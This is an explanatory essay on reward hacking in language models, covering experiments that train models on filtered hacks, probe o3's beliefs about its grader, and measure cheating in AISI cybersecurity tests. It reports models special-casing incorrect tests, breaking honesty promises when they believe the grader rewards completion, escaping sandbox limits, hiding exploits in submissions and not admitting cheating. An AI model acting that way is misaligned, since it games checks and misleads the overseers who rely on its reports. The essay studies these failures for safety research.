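Even when the training examples are correct, it can be hard to say whether the feedback was flawed. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that included an incorrect test case, along with a system prompt that encouraged hacking (writing a special case to pass the incorrect test). They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected ones that were not hacks, and used a language model to filter out any remaining hacks. They then trained models to imitate the 146 examples that were left, without the prompt that encouraged hacking. They call this procedure re-contextualization.

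GPT-4o hacked more after this training than before, although no training example contained a hack. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, hacked less. But every model tested hacked more after this training than after standard training.

The examples contained the model's reasoning as well as its final program. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test case as incorrect. Alex Turner, one of the post's authors, takes the result as evidence that training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a rewarded answer. The models learned to consider special cases, even though the final program in every example avoided them.

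Whether the feedback was flawed depends on which of the two standards from the pull-request case we apply. If feedback only has to select good outputs, it was perfect here, and the extra hacking comes entirely from generalization. If it also has to select good reasons, it was flawed, because it reinforced reasoning about how to satisfy the tests.

The label "goal misgeneralization" is awkward under either standard. According to Azarbal and colleagues, the effect can appear without any distribution shift between the training and test problems. A model that imitated its training data perfectly would never hack on such problems, so the training changed how the models reasoned without fully teaching them how the reasoning should end. One commenter guessed that much longer training would eventually reduce hacking, perhaps below its original rate. That result would support this reading.

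Commenters on the post also disagreed about the classification. One argued that goal misgeneralization had always been about policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons, so the result fit a familiar category. Another replied that in those stories the high reward serves the wrong goal, whereas these models had learned a reflex that did nothing to earn reward. The reply seems right about these data, since considering a special case and then rejecting it earns no more reward than never considering it.

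A more skeptical reading of the experiment is that the filter might have missed some hacks. Azarbal did find two or three that the language model had overlooked, and removed them by hand. But the dataset was small enough to check much of it manually, and the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version, where a hack is unmistakable. Another possibility is that a model's outputs carry hidden traces of the prompt that only a closely related model can pick up. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the result held across several base models.

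A more serious objection is that the reasoning was part of the text the models learned to imitate, so it is not surprising that they produced more of it. One commenter distinguished this effect from Turner's broader claim about computations inside the network, because training could make the same words more likely through a different computation from the one that first produced them. A natural control would be to train on the final programs alone. A commenter expected this to remove most of the increase, and Azarbal agreed that the control would be valuable.

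A commenter called it misleading to compare standard training with re-contextualized training and conclude that harmless examples cause nearly as much hacking as actual hacks. Standard training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, so it could teach a model to hack when told to.

### Rewarded exploits that spread

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studies models trained with a flawed reward. The models learned to exploit their training environments, and this behavior generalized to other kinds of misconduct. It generalized less when the researchers told the models during training that the exploit was permitted, a technique known as inoculation prompting.

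The exploit itself is specification gaming, because it earned reward in training. The other misconduct is a matter of generalization, since the grader rewarded exploits in particular tasks, not bad behavior in general. Inoculation prompting separates the two, because the grader still rewards the exploit but the model learns something different from the reward. A correct reward would have prevented both the exploit and the other misconduct, but the developers could reduce the other misconduct without correcting the reward.

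Højmark and colleagues attribute the spread to models learning to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task. Inoculation prompting narrows the gap between what the developers intend and what the grader rewards, so the model has less reason to separate the two. The researchers call it a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalization.

A competing explanation is that a model learns what kind of assistant it is. A commenter on Azarbal's post suggested something similar about that experiment, that training examples shape a model's conception of itself. A model that exploits a task it believes it should do honestly may learn to be dishonest more generally, whereas a model told that the exploit is allowed is only following instructions.

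A model whose only goal is the grader's approval should behave well under an accurate grader, but a model that has become generally dishonest might misbehave even where honesty scores higher. Misconduct that no grader rewards therefore fits general dishonesty better. It does not rule out approval-seeking, because a model can misjudge whether it is being graded or what the grader rewards.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

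A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues tell them apart by changing the model's beliefs instead of its reward. In effect, they make the model believe it is in a situation where the two kinds of model would act differently.

The researchers take two copies of a model and train each on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy's documents describe a grader that favors one programming style and users who favor another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then get the same programming tasks. If each copy writes in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

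The documents describe only what people and graders prefer. They never describe how an AI system behaves, because a model might simply imitate that behavior. Each preference is described in about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (word fragments), so each copy trains on about 20 million tokens. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might treat them as false or as signs of a test.

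An earlier attempt to change beliefs about one party at a time failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that serves its users could adopt a style because it assumes that users want whatever the grader rewards. Setting the users' preferences against the grader's removes this ambiguity.

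Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the rate at which a model uses feature f when it believes that the grader G favors f and another party D favors the alternative, written ¬f. The measure is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

where logit R is log(R / (1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm prevents a feature that is already very common or very rare from hiding a large change in the odds.

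The researchers tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained each to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against the other parties, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three features of style. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This is evidence that later versions were not just more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

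In the most striking test, a model could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to complete a task.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards task completion | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one.

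The 87% is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it had read any of the documents, so it doesn't show that the documents made the model more dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior, cutting the rate to 9%. The late version could therefore behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would score well. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that any document about honesty and promises makes those subjects more salient to the model.

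The role of a flawed reward is harder to determine. If the graders in the o3 run were accurate, siding with the grader is goal misgeneralization of the kind that correct rewards never penalize. If some of them rewarded exploits, the run also gave the model a direct incentive to put the grader first. Reward hacking is common when companies train models on coding tasks, so an inaccurate grader is a realistic possibility, and its effect could be large. A version of gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to hack shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

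The records of a training run may not show which failure occurred. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Training depends only on the program's verdicts. If the program accepted 1,000 answers, the run would have gone exactly the same way whether all of them were correct or 300 were hacks. The paper concludes that nobody can identify the correct answers from the training record, even if it includes the model's parameters at every step. Developers need separate evidence of correctness, such as human review of some answers.

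The o3 result may also not generalize to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. One negative result in a different model does not refute the finding about o3, but it is a good reason not to assume that RLVR always produces reward-seeking.

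Evidence from other models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, as one would expect if the model was using the representation. However, interfering with a network can also lower its reward simply by making it worse at its tasks.

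### How a trait spreads without a reward of its own

A grader scores outputs, not motives, so it is not obvious why thinking about graders should become more common in training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes how traits spread using the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In a simple case, where each output shows a fixed amount of the trait, the equation is

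T_{t+1} − T_t = Cov(ω_t, s)

T_t is the average level of the trait after t updates, s is how strongly an output shows it, and ω_t is the factor by which the next update multiplies that output's probability. If outputs that show the trait tend to gain probability, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads, whether or not it caused their success.

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about its grader. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 60%, so the average is 62%. If each update scales an attempt's probability in proportion to its success rate, the first update multiplies the share of attempts with this reasoning by 0.8/0.62, or about 1.29, raising it from 10% to 12.9%. After eight updates, the share is above one half.

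The grader in this example could be entirely accurate. Thinking about what a grader will check might help only because it makes a model read the instructions carefully. In that case the reward has no flaw, and the danger is in how the habit generalizes to tasks with weaker graders. If the extra successes come from exploits, the reward is also flawed. You can't tell from the reward curve how the trait is changing, because in the simulations reward followed the same path in every setting while the trait's path varied.

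Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring such pressures, and tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*). The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

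Suppose a model receives 1,000 updates in a single environment. All 1,000 could reinforce a habit that works only there, such as always returning answers in a certain format. If the developers spread the same updates evenly over 100 environments, only 10 can reinforce each local habit, but all 1,000 can still reinforce the strategy of working out what the grader checks and doing that.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model. Reward-seeking reasoning that is rarer at the start of training can still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between dominating and not dominating is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the reasoning's initial frequency requires multiplying the diversity by roughly the same factor for it to still dominate.

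This prediction complicates the usual advice to make training more varied. In CoinRun, training on more varied levels removed a local proxy, "move right", and left the agent with the intended goal. For a language model that knows about graders, more variety would still weaken local proxies but could strengthen a general one.

But "do what the user wants" also works in every environment and would benefit from the same 1,000 updates. Variety favors general strategies over local habits, but it doesn't in itself favor reward-seeking over the intended goal. Which of the two the model learns depends on how common each is at the start and how often the graders are wrong. Redwood Research notes that inoculation prompting can help because it lets a model with good motives score nearly as well as one that seeks reward. On this reading, the prediction is mostly a reason to make graders more accurate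 as training becomes more varied.

### How often do current models cheat?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, while staying within set limits. AISI counts any shortcut that the rules ban or that is outside the task's scope as cheating.

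| Model | Share of 475 runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some models searched the web for answers or probed the software that ran the test. Others bypassed the limits of their isolated environment or attacked systems other than the target.

With 475 runs per model, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the test. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same test setup. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

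These rates measure behavior, not its cause. Unless someone checks how a model got the flag, stealing it earns the same credit as finding it properly. The evaluation's grader is weak in that sense, and the cheating looks like specification gaming. But a model does not learn during an evaluation, so the tendency must come from training. The training graders may have rewarded similar shortcuts, or they may have been accurate while the model learned to pursue the result by any means.

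The rate of cheating also doesn't measure how often the model seeks reward. The instructions tell the model to find the flag, so a model that ignores the limits may be overeager to complete the task, with no thought of a grader. The model often writes no reasoning about cheating, which is compatible with overeagerness, with a habit that earlier training reinforced, and with reward-seeking that the model doesn't put into words. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could use contrasting documents, as in the o3 experiment, and see whether the cheating changes when the model believes that graders penalize cheating.

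The July figures may already be too high for the newest systems. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, described a report in December that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. More accurate graders in training could produce such a drop, but so could inoculation prompting, which changes what the model learns from the graders without changing the graders themselves.
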